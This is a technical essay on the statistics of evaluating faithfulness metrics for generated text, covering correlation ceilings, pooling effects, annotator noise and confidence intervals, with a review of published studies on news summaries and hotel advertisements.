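With yes/no labels, even a perfect metric cannot reach a Spearman correlation of 1 unless its own scores also contain ties. Suppose that a share p of the n outputs is faithful and that the metric has no ties. The relation between Spearman and AUC then follows in five steps:

1. The metric's ranks run from 1 for the lowest score to n for the highest, so their standard deviation is about n ÷ √12.
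2. The labels, written as 1 and 0, have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Replacing them with tied ranks changes nothing, because shifting or stretching a scale does not affect a correlation.
3. The average rank of the faithful outputs is n/2 × (2 AUC − 1) above that of the unfaithful ones. This gap is zero when AUC is 0.5 and n/2 when AUC is 1.
4. The covariance of ranks and labels is p(1 − p) times this gap.
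5. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation.

The result is:

Spearman ≈ √(3p(1 − p)) × (2 AUC − 1)

A metric that scores every faithful output above every unfaithful one has an AUC of 1, but its Spearman correlation with the human labels is 0.87 when half of the outputs are faithful and only 0.52 when a tenth are. The correlation is below 1 because the metric also ranks outputs within each group, whose labels are all tied. The maximum for Kendall's τ_b is even lower, at 0.71 and 0.42 for the same two shares. It is about √(2p(1 − p)), where p is the share of faithful outputs.

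In the six-output example, two thirds of the outputs count as faithful after the cut at 0.5. The Spearman correlation with these yes/no labels is 0.83, which happens to match the correlation with the original shares to two decimal places. With the yes/no labels, however, 0.83 is the highest value that any metric without ties could reach.

Graded labels largely remove the ceiling on Spearman correlation. The highest possible correlation is √(1 − Σpᵢ³), where pᵢ is the share of examples with label i, so five equally common ratings would allow a correlation of 0.98.

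In the 11 datasets of *TRUE*, the share of faithful texts ranges from 10.2% to 81.6%. The table applies the formula to five of them. The last column shows the correlation that a metric with an AUC of 0.8 would have on each dataset.

| Dataset | Share faithful | Highest possible Spearman | Spearman at an AUC of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC summaries from Maynez and colleagues | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.31 |
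| SummEval (news summaries) | 81.6% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| FRANK (news summaries) | 33.2% | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Q² (dialogue) | 57.7% | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| VitaminC (claims about Wikipedia) | 49.9% | 0.87 | 0.52 |

The other six datasets have ceilings between 0.82 and 0.87, so the share of faithful texts matters mainly for two widely used collections of news summaries. On those two, a low correlation may result more from the labels than from the metric.

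The ceiling also distorts comparisons between continuous scores and yes/no judges. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are faithful, and an LLM judge accepts 80 of these along with 20 unfaithful ones. Its yes/no answers tie in the same way as the labels, so its Spearman correlation can reach 0.78 despite 40 mistakes. A continuous metric that scored every faithful output above every unfaithful one would get only 0.52. The metric correctly has the higher AUC, at 1 versus 0.89 for the judge.

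### Single outputs and whole systems

All the correlations so far are example-level, meaning they use the scores of individual outputs. For a system-level correlation, researchers average the metric scores and the human scores for each system (the model or program that wrote the outputs), then correlate the averages. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries from 16 systems, so a system-level correlation on it has only 16 data points.

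Averaging can turn a weak example-level correlation into a strong system-level one. Suppose the average quality of systems varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, and both the metric and the human scores reflect this. Within each system, both scores also vary between outputs with a standard deviation of 0.3, but the metric's variation is unrelated to the annotators'. The correlation across individual outputs is then 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.10. Averaging 100 outputs per system reduces the standard deviation of the unrelated variation from 0.3 to 0.03, so the system-level correlation is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0009) = 0.92.

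A metric can track human judgments of whole systems much better than judgments of single outputs. According to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019), BLEU correlated above 0.9 with human judgments of systems that translated into English, but below 0.5 with judgments of single segments. A metric like this can help a developer choose between two systems, but it would be a poor filter for individual outputs.

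*TRUE* recommends AUC mainly because someone filtering outputs has to accept or reject each one, and a system-level correlation does not show how often those decisions would be right. AUC summarizes how many unfaithful texts a metric catches and how many faithful ones it wrongly rejects, without anyone having to choose a cut-off first.

The argument holds only against system-level correlations, not example-level ones. *TRUE* cites the FRANK study as earlier work that used system-level correlations, but that study correlated the scores of individual summaries. A better reason to prefer AUC is that correlations with yes/no labels have a ceiling, while AUC can reach 1 whatever share of the texts is faithful. For graded labels, such as the percentages in the hotel study, a rank correlation is better because AUC would discard the grades.

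The share of correct decisions depends on the cut-off and on how many of the outputs are faithful, so an AUC of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of decisions will be right.

### When pooling creates a correlation

An example-level correlation can still reflect differences between systems if researchers pool their outputs. Suppose a good system's three outputs have metric scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and human scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. A bad system's outputs have metric scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and human scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. The correlation is 0 within each system but 0.94 across all six outputs. AUC has the same problem. If researchers split the human scores into two labels at 0.5, the AUC is 1, even though the metric cannot pick out the better outputs of either system.

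*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) found this pattern in 2,250 news summaries from nine combinations of model and dataset. The share of summaries with errors ranged from 24% to 97% across the combinations, so a metric could do well just by distinguishing between them. For FEQA, a metric that generates questions and compares the answers, the line fitted through all the data rose clearly, but the lines fitted to each combination were almost flat.

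The FRANK study therefore used partial correlation, which here means subtracting each group's average metric score and average human score from the scores of its outputs, then correlating the remainders. In the six-output example, this reduces the correlation from 0.94 to 0. FEQA's partial Pearson correlation was 0.00.

Other researchers have used the same data without this step. *HaRiM+* (2022) mentions the recommendation but does not follow it, so that its setup matches other work. Two correlations reported on FRANK may therefore differ only because one includes the differences between systems.

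Pooling outputs from different sources can cause the same problem. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) examined 26 translation metrics, one of which used only the source text. Its pooled Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.262, which ranked 13th, ahead of BLEU at 0.149. Presumably it had learned which texts are hard to translate. When they compared only translations of the same text, its correlation was 0. They propose correlating the differences between outputs that share a source, which requires at least two outputs per source.

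Some evidence also favors pooling. Gao and colleagues compared 12 ways of correlating metrics with human scores, using 32 metrics and six datasets. Pooled Pearson correlation distinguished best between metrics and ranked them most consistently when the researchers split the data in half. But a consistent ranking isn't necessarily valid, since a metric that ignores the output could also get a similar rank in both halves.

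Whether pooling is appropriate depends on how people will use the score. Someone filtering a mixed collection with a single cut-off needs to compare outputs from different sources and systems, so a pooled correlation suits that task if the test data have a similar mix. A developer choosing the best of several outputs from one model needs the correlation within that model.

### Restricted range

A metric's correlation is usually higher on a mix of very good and very bad outputs than on outputs of similar quality, because large differences are easier to detect. If the relationship is a straight line with constant scatter around it, and the spread of the metric's scores changes by a factor u, the new correlation is:

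r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With the metric's precision unchanged, a correlation of 0.67 would fall to 0.41 if the spread halved and rise to 0.87 if it doubled.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, measured how well metrics agree with human ratings when real systems have similar scores. On SummEval, BERTScore, which compares texts by the numerical representations of their words, had a Kendall correlation of 0.77 with human ratings of relevance. When they kept only the 20% of system pairs whose scores were closest, the correlation fell to 0.42. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.45 across all pairs, but only 0.08 for systems less than half a point apart. Researchers reported an average improvement of half a point for new summarizers.

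These were comparisons with references rather than tests of faithfulness. The closest 20% on SummEval is also only 24 pairs, so the figures are imprecise. But research on translation found a similar pattern. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes metrics that correlated at up to 0.9 with human judgment across many systems, yet sometimes negatively across the best four. It also warns that one unusually bad system can account for much of a high correlation. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) therefore recommends continually collecting new human judgments on current systems, which are likely to be closer in quality.

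### Noisy annotators

A standard formula gives the effect of random errors in the human labels:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of metric × reliability of human scores)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that would reappear if someone repeated the measurement. Word overlap gives the same result every time, so its reliability in this sense is 1, and only the reliability of the human ratings limits the observed correlation. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a metric that matched the true scores perfectly would have a correlation of 0.71 with them.

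Average ratings become more reliable with more annotators per output. If one annotator's ratings have reliability a, the average of k annotators has a reliability of ka ÷ (1 + (k − 1)a). If the agreement of 0.22 that Tang and colleagues found for BBC summaries is roughly the reliability of one annotator, three annotators would have a reliability of 0.46, which limits the observed correlation to 0.68. Twenty annotators would raise the limit to 0.92. For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, where agreement was 0.04, the limit with three annotators would be 0.33. Correlations in the hotel study, which had about 20 annotators per text, could therefore be higher than in studies with three, even if its metrics were no better.

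Researchers could divide by the same square root to estimate the true correlation, but the result would be only as accurate as their estimate of reliability. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) notes that label noise prevents any metric from looking perfect, and that the real upper limit is unclear.

The formula also assumes that the errors are random. Shared mistakes can make the correlation too high rather than too low. For example, annotators may wrongly mark a detail as unfaithful because they can't quickly find its words in the source, and word overlap will often penalize the same detail.

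Label errors also lower AUC. *TRUE* found 10 wrong labels in a random sample of 100 texts. If a tenth of all labels are wrong at random and half of the texts are truly faithful, a perfect metric gets an AUC of 0.90. If only a tenth of the texts are faithful, it gets 0.74, because half of the texts labelled faithful are then mislabelled. The share of faithful texts can therefore greatly affect the highest possible AUC, but only when some labels are wrong.

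### How precise is a correlation from 120 texts?

A correlation from a small sample could have come out quite differently with other texts. The usual way to express this is a 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true correlation in about 95% of repeated studies. For Spearman, an approximate interval takes three steps:

1. Convert the correlation r to z = arctanh(r), which has a more regular distribution.
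2. Add and subtract 1.96 × √(1 + r²/2) ÷ √(n − 3).
3. Convert both ends back with tanh, the inverse function.

The hotel study found a correlation of 0.63 for coverage. If we assume 120 texts, z is 0.741 and the margin is 0.198, so z ranges from 0.543 to 0.940 and the correlation from about 0.50 to 0.74. For 0.67, the top of the published range, the interval is about 0.54 to 0.77. Halving the margin takes about four times as many texts. With 480 texts, the interval for 0.63 would be 0.57 to 0.69. With 16 data points, as in a system-level correlation on SummEval, it would be 0.15 to 0.87.

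This method assumes that scores are normally distributed and data points are independent, and faithfulness data often violate both assumptions. Ten summaries of the same article, for example, provide less information than summaries of ten different articles. Bootstrapping doesn't require normally distributed scores. A program draws 120 texts at random from the original 120, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the correlation. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

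When the data come from several systems, researchers also have to resample the systems if they want the conclusion to apply to new ones. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested this by calculating intervals on half of the systems and documents, then checking whether the intervals contained the correlation on the other half. At the system level, nominal 95% intervals contained it 58% to 70% of the time when only documents were resampled, and 82% to 98% when both were. Intervals from the formula based on arctanh contained it 72% to 87% of the time.

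The better intervals are also very wide. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, the system-level Kendall correlation could be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 might put anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) also found wide intervals, which narrowed as the number of annotated summaries grew.

### Comparing two metrics on the same texts

Suppose two metrics have correlations with human judgment of 0.63 and 0.67 on the same 120 texts. One metric could still be better even though their confidence intervals overlap almost completely, because both correlations depend on the same sample. If the sample happens to contain many easy texts, both correlations will be too high, but the difference between them will change much less. A paired test accounts for this shared error.

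The effect of pairing depends on how similar the metrics are. Williams' test, a standard paired test for correlations, converts the difference into a t value, and with 120 texts a t above about 2 counts as significant. If the two metrics correlate at only 0.5 with each other, the gap of 0.04 gives a t of 0.6, which could easily be chance. If they correlate at 0.97, the same gap gives a t of 2.4. Readers therefore can't tell whether the gap is significant if they have only each metric's correlation with human judgment.

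Williams' test assumes normally distributed scores, and Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead:

1. Put both metrics on the same scale and calculate the difference between their correlations with the human scores.
2. For each output, swap the two metrics' scores with a probability of one half.
3. Recalculate the difference, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Count how often the shuffled difference is larger than the original one.

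If the metrics are equally good, randomly swapping their scores should make no systematic difference, so an observed difference that the swaps rarely exceed is unlikely to be due to chance. To compare the tests, Deutsch and colleagues applied them to ROUGE-1 and a weakened version that used only some of each summary's words. The permutation test detected the difference most often, while Williams' test almost never did.

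Comparing many metrics also increases the risk of false findings. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* compares 20 metrics, which makes 190 pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, about nine or ten of these pairs would appear to differ by chance even if all 20 metrics were equally good. A stricter threshold prevents most of these false findings but makes real differences harder to detect.

### Counting the labels a metric saves

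Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, value a metric by how much human work it can replace. They combine human labels for a small sample with metric scores for everything:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (metric average on the other outputs − metric average on the sample)

The weight λ controls how much the metric contributes to the estimate. Suppose annotators accept 70% of a sample of 200 outputs, while the metric averages 0.78 on the same sample and 0.80 on 10,000 other outputs. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.70 + (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.72. The metric's average on the sample is too high, but this doesn't bias the estimate, which uses only the difference between the metric's two averages.

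With the best λ and many more unlabelled outputs than labelled ones, the share of human labels that the metric saves is roughly the square of its Pearson correlation with the human scores. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the labels, and 0.67 saves 45%. To compare two systems, Gao, Sicilia and Shi apply the same rule to the differences between the systems' scores on each source. They tested the method on six translation datasets, where it needed fewer labels than human evaluation alone. A metric with a negative correlation can also save labels, since λ can be negative. But the savings apply only to averages, and a correlation of 0.67 still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single output.

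## What did studies of news summaries find?

Early studies of news summaries had conflicting results. In 2020, one study found a correlation of 0.43 between entailment scores and human judgments of faithfulness, and another found a correlation of about zero, although both used summaries of BBC articles. Most of the difference probably comes from the NLI models they used, and later models have done much better than either.

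Most of this research uses two collections of news articles and summaries. One contains articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and summarizers trained on it copy most of their wording from the articles. The other, XSum, contains BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and summarizers trained on it rephrase almost everything. In *FEQA*, 13% to 50% of the three-word sequences in the annotated summary sentences for CNN and Daily Mail articles did not occur in the article, compared with 97% to 99% for BBC articles.

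### Choosing the best of several summaries

In the first test, *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) examined whether an NLI model could pick a correct summary from several alternatives. The researchers took five summaries from the same summarizer for each of 200 CNN and Daily Mail articles and had crowd workers label them correct or incorrect. For 107 articles, the five included both kinds, so a perfect scoring method would have ranked a correct summary first every time.

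They gave each summary sentence the score of the article sentence that best supported it, averaged these scores over each summary, and ranked the five alternative summaries by their averages. The table shows how often an incorrect summary came first.

| Ranking method | Incorrect summary in first place |
|---|---|
| Decomposable attention (NLI model) | 51.4% |
| Random order | 50.7% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoder (NLI model) | 45.8% |
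| The summarizer's own ranking | 42.1% |
| ESIM (NLI model) | 39.3% |
| InferSent (NLI model) | 38.3% |
| BERT (NLI model) | 28.0% |

Two of the five NLI models did worse than the summarizer's own ranking, and two did slightly better. BERT, also the most accurate on standard NLI tests, did much better but still left more than half of the errors.

Falke and colleagues then used ESIM to choose among 100 alternatives for each of 100 new articles, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. This is weak evidence against entailment scores. The summaries were better for 11 articles and worse for 14, a difference that could easily be chance, and BERT was not available for this experiment. Choosing from 100 alternatives is also harder than choosing from five, because there are more bad summaries that the model might score too highly.

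In one example of what went wrong, the article reports that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife opened for inspection a day after his death. An incorrect summary sentence states that the home "was built for inspection". All five models gave this sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%, probably because nearly all of its words occur in the article. BERT scored the correct alternative only slightly higher, at 99%.

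BERT was far ahead of ESIM on whole summaries but slightly behind it on single sentences. On 373 pairs of one correct and one incorrect sentence, BERT ranked the incorrect sentence above the correct one in 35.9% of cases and ESIM did so in 32.4%. People made the same mistake in 16.1% of cases.

Maynez and colleagues ran a similar test on 500 BBC articles. For each article, they chose whichever of four systems' summaries had the highest entailment score. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. Choosing at random would have given about 23.5%, the average for the four systems. More than two thirds of the chosen summaries were still unfaithful, though for some articles all four candidates may have been unfaithful.

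The choice also reduced similarity to the reference, as measured by ROUGE-1, from 38.4 to 35.9, partly because three of the four systems had much lower ROUGE scores than the best one. When Maynez and colleagues trained the NLI model further on their own human labels, the share of faithful summaries barely changed, at 31.7%, but ROUGE-1 rose to 37.3.

*Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (Barrantes et al., 2020) repeated the ranking task of Falke and colleagues with models trained on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool existing NLI models. These models were significantly more accurate than the earlier ones.

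### Two studies with opposite results

For their correlations, Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators mark the unfaithful words in 2,500 summaries. Each of the 500 articles had four summaries from summarization systems and one human-written reference. Agreement among the annotators was between 0.67 and 0.73, much higher than crowd workers usually achieve on this task.

A large BERT model scored entailment, with the whole article as the premise. The model was trained on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from several genres. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.431 with faithfulness and 0.264 with factuality. ROUGE and BERTScore, both computed against the reference summary, had correlations of at most 0.197 with faithfulness.

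Even this entailment score was unreliable as an absolute measure. It labelled 41.8% of the best system's summaries as entailed, although annotators considered only 26.9% faithful. It also overestimated the share of faithful summaries by 8 to 14 percentage points for the other three systems and the references.

*FEQA* compared outputs with the source instead. Its human score for each sentence was the share of five crowd workers who judged it faithful. The study covered 748 sentences from CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 286 from BBC summaries. The table shows the Spearman correlations from both studies.

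| Score | Maynez and colleagues, BBC | *FEQA*, BBC | *FEQA*, CNN and Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 against the reference | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-2 against the reference | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| ROUGE-1 against the source | – | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| ROUGE-2 against the source | – | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| BLEU against the source | – | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| Entailment | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Question answering | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

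Word overlap with the source correlated weakly with faithfulness on the CNN and Daily Mail sentences and not at all on the BBC sentences. *FEQA* describes overlap with the reference summary as clearly worse on the CNN and Daily Mail sentences, but the two correlations in its table are nearly identical.

The two studies' results also differ on question answering, for which each introduced its own metric. Laban and colleagues later tested the version from *FEQA* on six collections of news summaries, where its average balanced accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 61.3% for a simple entailment score for the whole article. The advantage of question answering in the original study did not carry over to these collections.

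### Why the entailment results differ

The most likely cause is the NLI model. *FEQA* used ESIM, the same type of model that Falke and colleagues had found unreliable. Their copy of ESIM came from the same software library and was trained on SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, which are very different from news. Maynez and colleagues used a larger model trained on more varied data.

Laban and colleagues found support for this explanation when they changed only the NLI model and kept the scoring method the same. An older model trained on SNLI had a balanced accuracy of 56.9%. A BERT-type model trained on the same data reached 66.6%, and a larger one trained on MultiNLI reached 70.9%.

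The choice of sentences also matters, mainly for the CNN and Daily Mail results. *FEQA* left out sentences that were exact copies of an article sentence or of part of one. Such copies made up 14% to 70% of the output, depending on the summarizer. Most of them would have been faithful and had high overlap and entailment scores, so removing them narrowed the range of scores and probably lowered both correlations. The correlation for overlap may therefore be higher than 0.16 on the full output.

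The filter cannot explain the BBC results, because the summarizers had not copied any of those sentences. *FEQA* also removed nonsensical sentences, such as one in which Stoke City beats Stoke City, whereas Maynez and colleagues kept them. This difference probably had little effect, because the correlation between incoherence and faithfulness in their data was only 0.07.

The smaller sample isn't enough to explain the gap either. With 286 sentences, a measured correlation of −0.04 has a 95% interval of about −0.15 to 0.08. A weak positive correlation is possible, but 0.43 is far outside the interval.

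The word overlap results in *FEQA* also depend on an unusual calculation, which compared each output sentence with every article sentence separately and averaged the scores. Suppose a sentence shares all its words with one of 40 article sentences and a tenth of its words with each of the others. Its average is (1 + 39 × 0.1) ÷ 40 = 0.12. An invented sentence that shares a tenth of its words with every article sentence gets 0.10, so the two scores are nearly the same.

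*FEQA* reports that the average score consistently had a higher correlation than the highest score. Laban and colleagues found the opposite for entailment, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1% using the highest score and 62.8% using the average. *FEQA* did not test coverage, which compares the output with the whole article at once.

Coverage might not have done much better on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. For three of the four summarizers, less than 1% of the words in the output were new, so coverage would have been close to 1 for both faithful and unfaithful sentences. About 30% of the words in the BBC summaries were new, so coverage could vary more there, but many of those words were harmless rephrasing.

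### What made entailment scores better?

Laban and colleagues argued that earlier attempts had failed because researchers gave whole documents to models trained on single sentences. Their method, SummaC, scores sentence pairs instead. The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over six collections of news summaries.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Named entities that also occur in the article | 56.8% |
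| Entailment, whole article | 61.3% |
| QuestEval (question answering) | 69.4% |
| SummaC, highest score per sentence | 72.1% |
| SummaC, trained version | 74.4% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic for practical use, because Laban and colleagues used human labels to choose a separate cut-off for each collection. Someone applying the score to a new kind of text usually has no such labels. But both versions of SummaC also scored higher than the other methods on AUC, which needs no cut-off.

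Sentence splitting cannot fully explain the improvement. Falke and colleagues had already used the same formula as the simpler version of SummaC, with poor results for four of their five models. One of the four, the decomposable attention model, did little better in SummaC, where it reached 56.9%. Splitting also made no difference to the model trained on both VitaminC and MultiNLI. The size of the gain is uncertain even for the model trained only on MultiNLI, because Laban and colleagues give two figures for whole-article scoring with what appears to be the same model, 61.3% and 56.4%. Splitting therefore added either 9 or 14 points.

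*TRUE* showed that a large enough model can perform well without splitting the source. Its main entailment score came from T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on ANLI. This model read the source as a single input and averaged an AUC of 81.5. SummaC averaged 81.4 with a much smaller model. A smaller T5 with the same training averaged 76.8, so size alone added almost 5 points.

Long articles remained harder to score. In *TRUE*, AUC for the three best metrics, including SummaC, fell once the source was longer than about 200 words. But T5-11B still scored above 82.5 on sources of more than 500 words, which would have been surprising after the early failures with whole documents.

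The remaining errors were often small changes to otherwise correct text. In one example from *TRUE*, French police question the presidential candidate François Fillon and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work, which the output changes to claims that she "worked illegally". The researchers inspected 80 examples where all three of the best metrics disagreed with the human label, and in 35 of them the label seemed to be wrong.

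Steen and colleagues tried to get similar results from their much smaller model. They subtracted the contradiction probability, averaged several runs, and changed the training data. To teach the model to ignore remarks that need no support from the source, they added such remarks to ANLI examples without changing the labels. Together, the three changes raised average AUC on nine datasets from 79.8 to 83.2, above T5-11B's.

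Most of this gain came from dialogue. On one dialogue dataset, AUC rose from 81.8 to 92.5. On the five sets of news summaries, the average rose only from 77.7 to 79.5, while T5-11B averaged 82.7. The smaller model therefore performs well for the computation it needs, but it was not the best choice for news when accuracy mattered more than saving computation. The added remarks did help with CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Steen and colleagues could not fully explain why, but they suspect that the model also learned to ignore irrelevant text in general.

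Training on summaries brought a larger improvement. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) used a large language model to label 1.4 million machine-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles as faithful or unfaithful. Adding these to the training data of T5-11B made it a trained checker rather than a plain NLI model, and raised its average AUC on the same five sets from 82.7 to 87.8. The language model that supplied the labels scored 84.9.

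Artificial errors were less useful as training data. Earlier researchers had produced unfaithful examples by altering correct summaries, for instance by swapping names or numbers. Gekhman and colleagues trained T5-11B on one such dataset, Falsesum, made from CNN and Daily Mail articles. The model averaged 87.2 on summaries of articles from the same outlets, but only 69.7 on BBC summaries. The same model trained on ANLI alone averaged 81.1 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 85.0 on the BBC summaries.

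### How did word overlap do in the larger comparison?

*TRUE* also includes simple overlap scores computed against the source. The table compares them with the two entailment methods and with Q², a metric based on question answering. The first five datasets contain news summaries, and the rest contain dialogue, paraphrases and claims about Wikipedia. Figures are AUC multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Word F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | SummaC | T5-11B | Q² |
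|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | 76.1 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 89.1 | 89.4 | 87.8 |
| SummEval | 61.4 | 68.8 | 60.2 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 78.8 |
| BBC summaries from Maynez and colleagues | 46.2 | 47.5 | 49.3 | 71.3 | 77.9 | 68.7 |
| QAGS, CNN and Daily Mail | 63.8 | 67.1 | 63.9 | 80.9 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| QAGS, BBC | 51.1 | 52.9 | 48.6 | 78.1 | 83.8 | 70.9 |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 86.4 | 86.4 | 84.6 | 82.0 | 82.6 | 79.7 |
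| Q² (dialogue) | 65.9 | 66.8 | 64.3 | 77.4 | 72.7 | 80.9 |
| DialFact (dialogue) | 72.3 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 84.1 | 77.7 | 86.1 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 51.1 | 82.2 | 77.3 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 89.7 |
| FEVER (claims) | 51.8 | 49.9 | 51.1 | – | 93.2 | 88.4 |
| VitaminC (claims) | 61.4 | 59.9 | 59.6 | – | 88.3 | 81.4 |
| Average without the last two | 63.8 | 69.2 | 66.5 | 81.4 | 81.5 | 80.7 |

The table omits SummaC's results on FEVER and VitaminC because its NLI model had trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER.

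The two QAGS datasets allow the cleanest comparison of copied and rephrased summaries, because their annotators followed the same procedure. Overlap scores reached 64 to 67 on the copied CNN and Daily Mail summaries but only 49 to 53 on the rephrased BBC summaries, which is about as good as guessing. T5-11B's entailment scores did equally well on both. The overlap results agree with *FEQA*, but the T5-11B results show that entailment scores don't always fail on rephrased text.

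The strong results for word overlap on FRANK are less convincing because that dataset pools summaries from both collections, and the BBC summaries contain errors more often.

The low results on BBC summaries also have a weakness, because F1 is low for any short summary of a long article, as in the hotel example. In the data from Maynez and colleagues, the average article has 383 words and the average summary 19. Even if every word of such a summary occurred in the article, F1 could not exceed 2 × 19 ÷ (19 + 383) = 0.095. The actual averages were 0.079 for faithful summaries and 0.084 for unfaithful ones.

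A long summary of a short article therefore tends to get a higher F1 than a short summary of a long article, whether or not either is faithful. The average ROUGE-L scores, 0.044 and 0.047, are so low that ROUGE-L must have the same problem. BLEU would have it too, unless the researchers turned off its penalty for short outputs. These results show that common overlap metrics with their usual settings are poor at detecting unfaithful BBC summaries, but they don't show how well coverage would have detected them.

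### How have results on the BBC summaries changed?

Several later studies tested their methods on the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated, so this dataset gives a rough history of progress.

| Method | Source of the result | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, whole article, MultiNLI | Laban and colleagues | 59.4 |
| Named entities that also occur in the article | Laban and colleagues | 61.7 |
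| SummaC, highest score per sentence | Laban and colleagues | 58.0 |
| SummaC, highest score per sentence | *TRUE* | 71.3 |
| NLI model with 350 million parameters | Steen and colleagues | 74.6 |
| The same model with all three changes | Steen and colleagues | 74.5 |
| T5-11B trained on ANLI | *TRUE* | 77.9 |
| T5-11B with 1.4 million labelled summaries added | Gekhman and colleagues | 78.1 |
| WeCheck, another trained checker | Gekhman and colleagues | 83.0 |

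The two results for SummaC are hard to reconcile. Laban and colleagues used only half of the summaries, but the 13-point gap is too large to be explained by that. The published software may have had different settings from those in the original experiments. If the lower figure is right, simply checking names and places worked better than SummaC on these summaries.

Retraining can also change the results. When Gekhman and colleagues trained their own T5-11B on ANLI, it scored 73.9 on this dataset, compared with 77.9 in *TRUE*. Its score was 6 points lower on SummEval and 4 points higher on the BBC part of QAGS. A difference of a few points on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

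The AUC in the first row of the table is also surprisingly low, given the correlation of 0.431 that Maynez and colleagues found with a similar method. The later studies label summaries by majority vote, which makes 10.2% of them faithful. With these labels, an AUC of 59.4 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of only about 0.10, and even T5-11B's would be about 0.29. A correlation of 0.431 would require an AUC of 91, which is higher than any in the table.

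The original correlation probably used different labels. In their main results, Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as unfaithful only if all three annotators had marked the same word. About 23% of the summaries are faithful by that rule, and a correlation of 0.431 with those labels would correspond to an AUC of about 79. They may instead have used a graded score for the correlation, such as the share of words that annotators marked. Either way, the two numbers don't show that entailment scores got worse after 2020.

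Progress on this dataset has been slower than on other news summaries. The extra training data from Gekhman and colleagues raised AUC by 8 points on SummEval but by only 0.2 here. One reason may be that their labelled summaries were all of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Mistakes in the human labels may also contribute, since they have a larger effect when few texts are faithful.

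## Where has simple word overlap done as well as trained models?

Word overlap has matched or beaten most trained metrics on hotel advertisements and on answers to questions about a passage. The hotel result is weaker than it looks, because the same scores did much worse on a second set of advertisements. A study of medical notes also supports simple metrics, but it compared the notes with reference texts rather than with the source.

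### The hotel advertisements

Schmidtová and colleagues studied "highlights", short advertisements that a language model writes from a hotel's description and reviews. Each hotel should get about ten different highlights, so there is no single correct text to use as a reference, and all the scores compare a highlight with the hotel's description instead.

One description is of a Dubai hotel a five-minute walk from the Mall of the Emirates. A faithful highlight reads "Shop in the Mall of the Emirates thanks to the hotel's convenient location", while an unfaithful one mentions views across the Hudson River to New Jersey and Liberty Island. If "hotel's" counts as "hotel", 7 of the faithful highlight's 13 words appear in the printed excerpt of the description, for a coverage of 0.54. Only 3 of the unfaithful highlight's 16 words appear there ("the", "and" and "from"), for a coverage of 0.19.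 The faithful highlight scores far below 1 because advertising language such as "convenient location" rarely comes from the description, but the unfaithful one scores much lower because its place names are invented.

The main test used 120 highlights written by PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. Thirty people judged each highlight as having no error, a hallucination, a contradiction or both. Every annotator also saw one text with an obvious hallucination, and the researchers discarded the judgments of anyone who missed it, which left 19 to 22 per highlight. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each score and the share of the remaining annotators who saw an error, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means the score tended to rise with faithfulness.

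| Score | Type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT entailment | NLI model from 2024 | 0.67 |
| Coverage, word forms | word overlap | 0.63 |
| AlignScore, best version | trained checker | 0.58 |
| BERTScore | similarity of word representations | 0.57 |
| BLEU without penalty | word overlap | 0.51 |
| LaBSE | similarity of whole texts | 0.12 |
| DeBERTa entailment | older NLI model | 0.08 |
| Named-entity overlap | word overlap | 0.05 |

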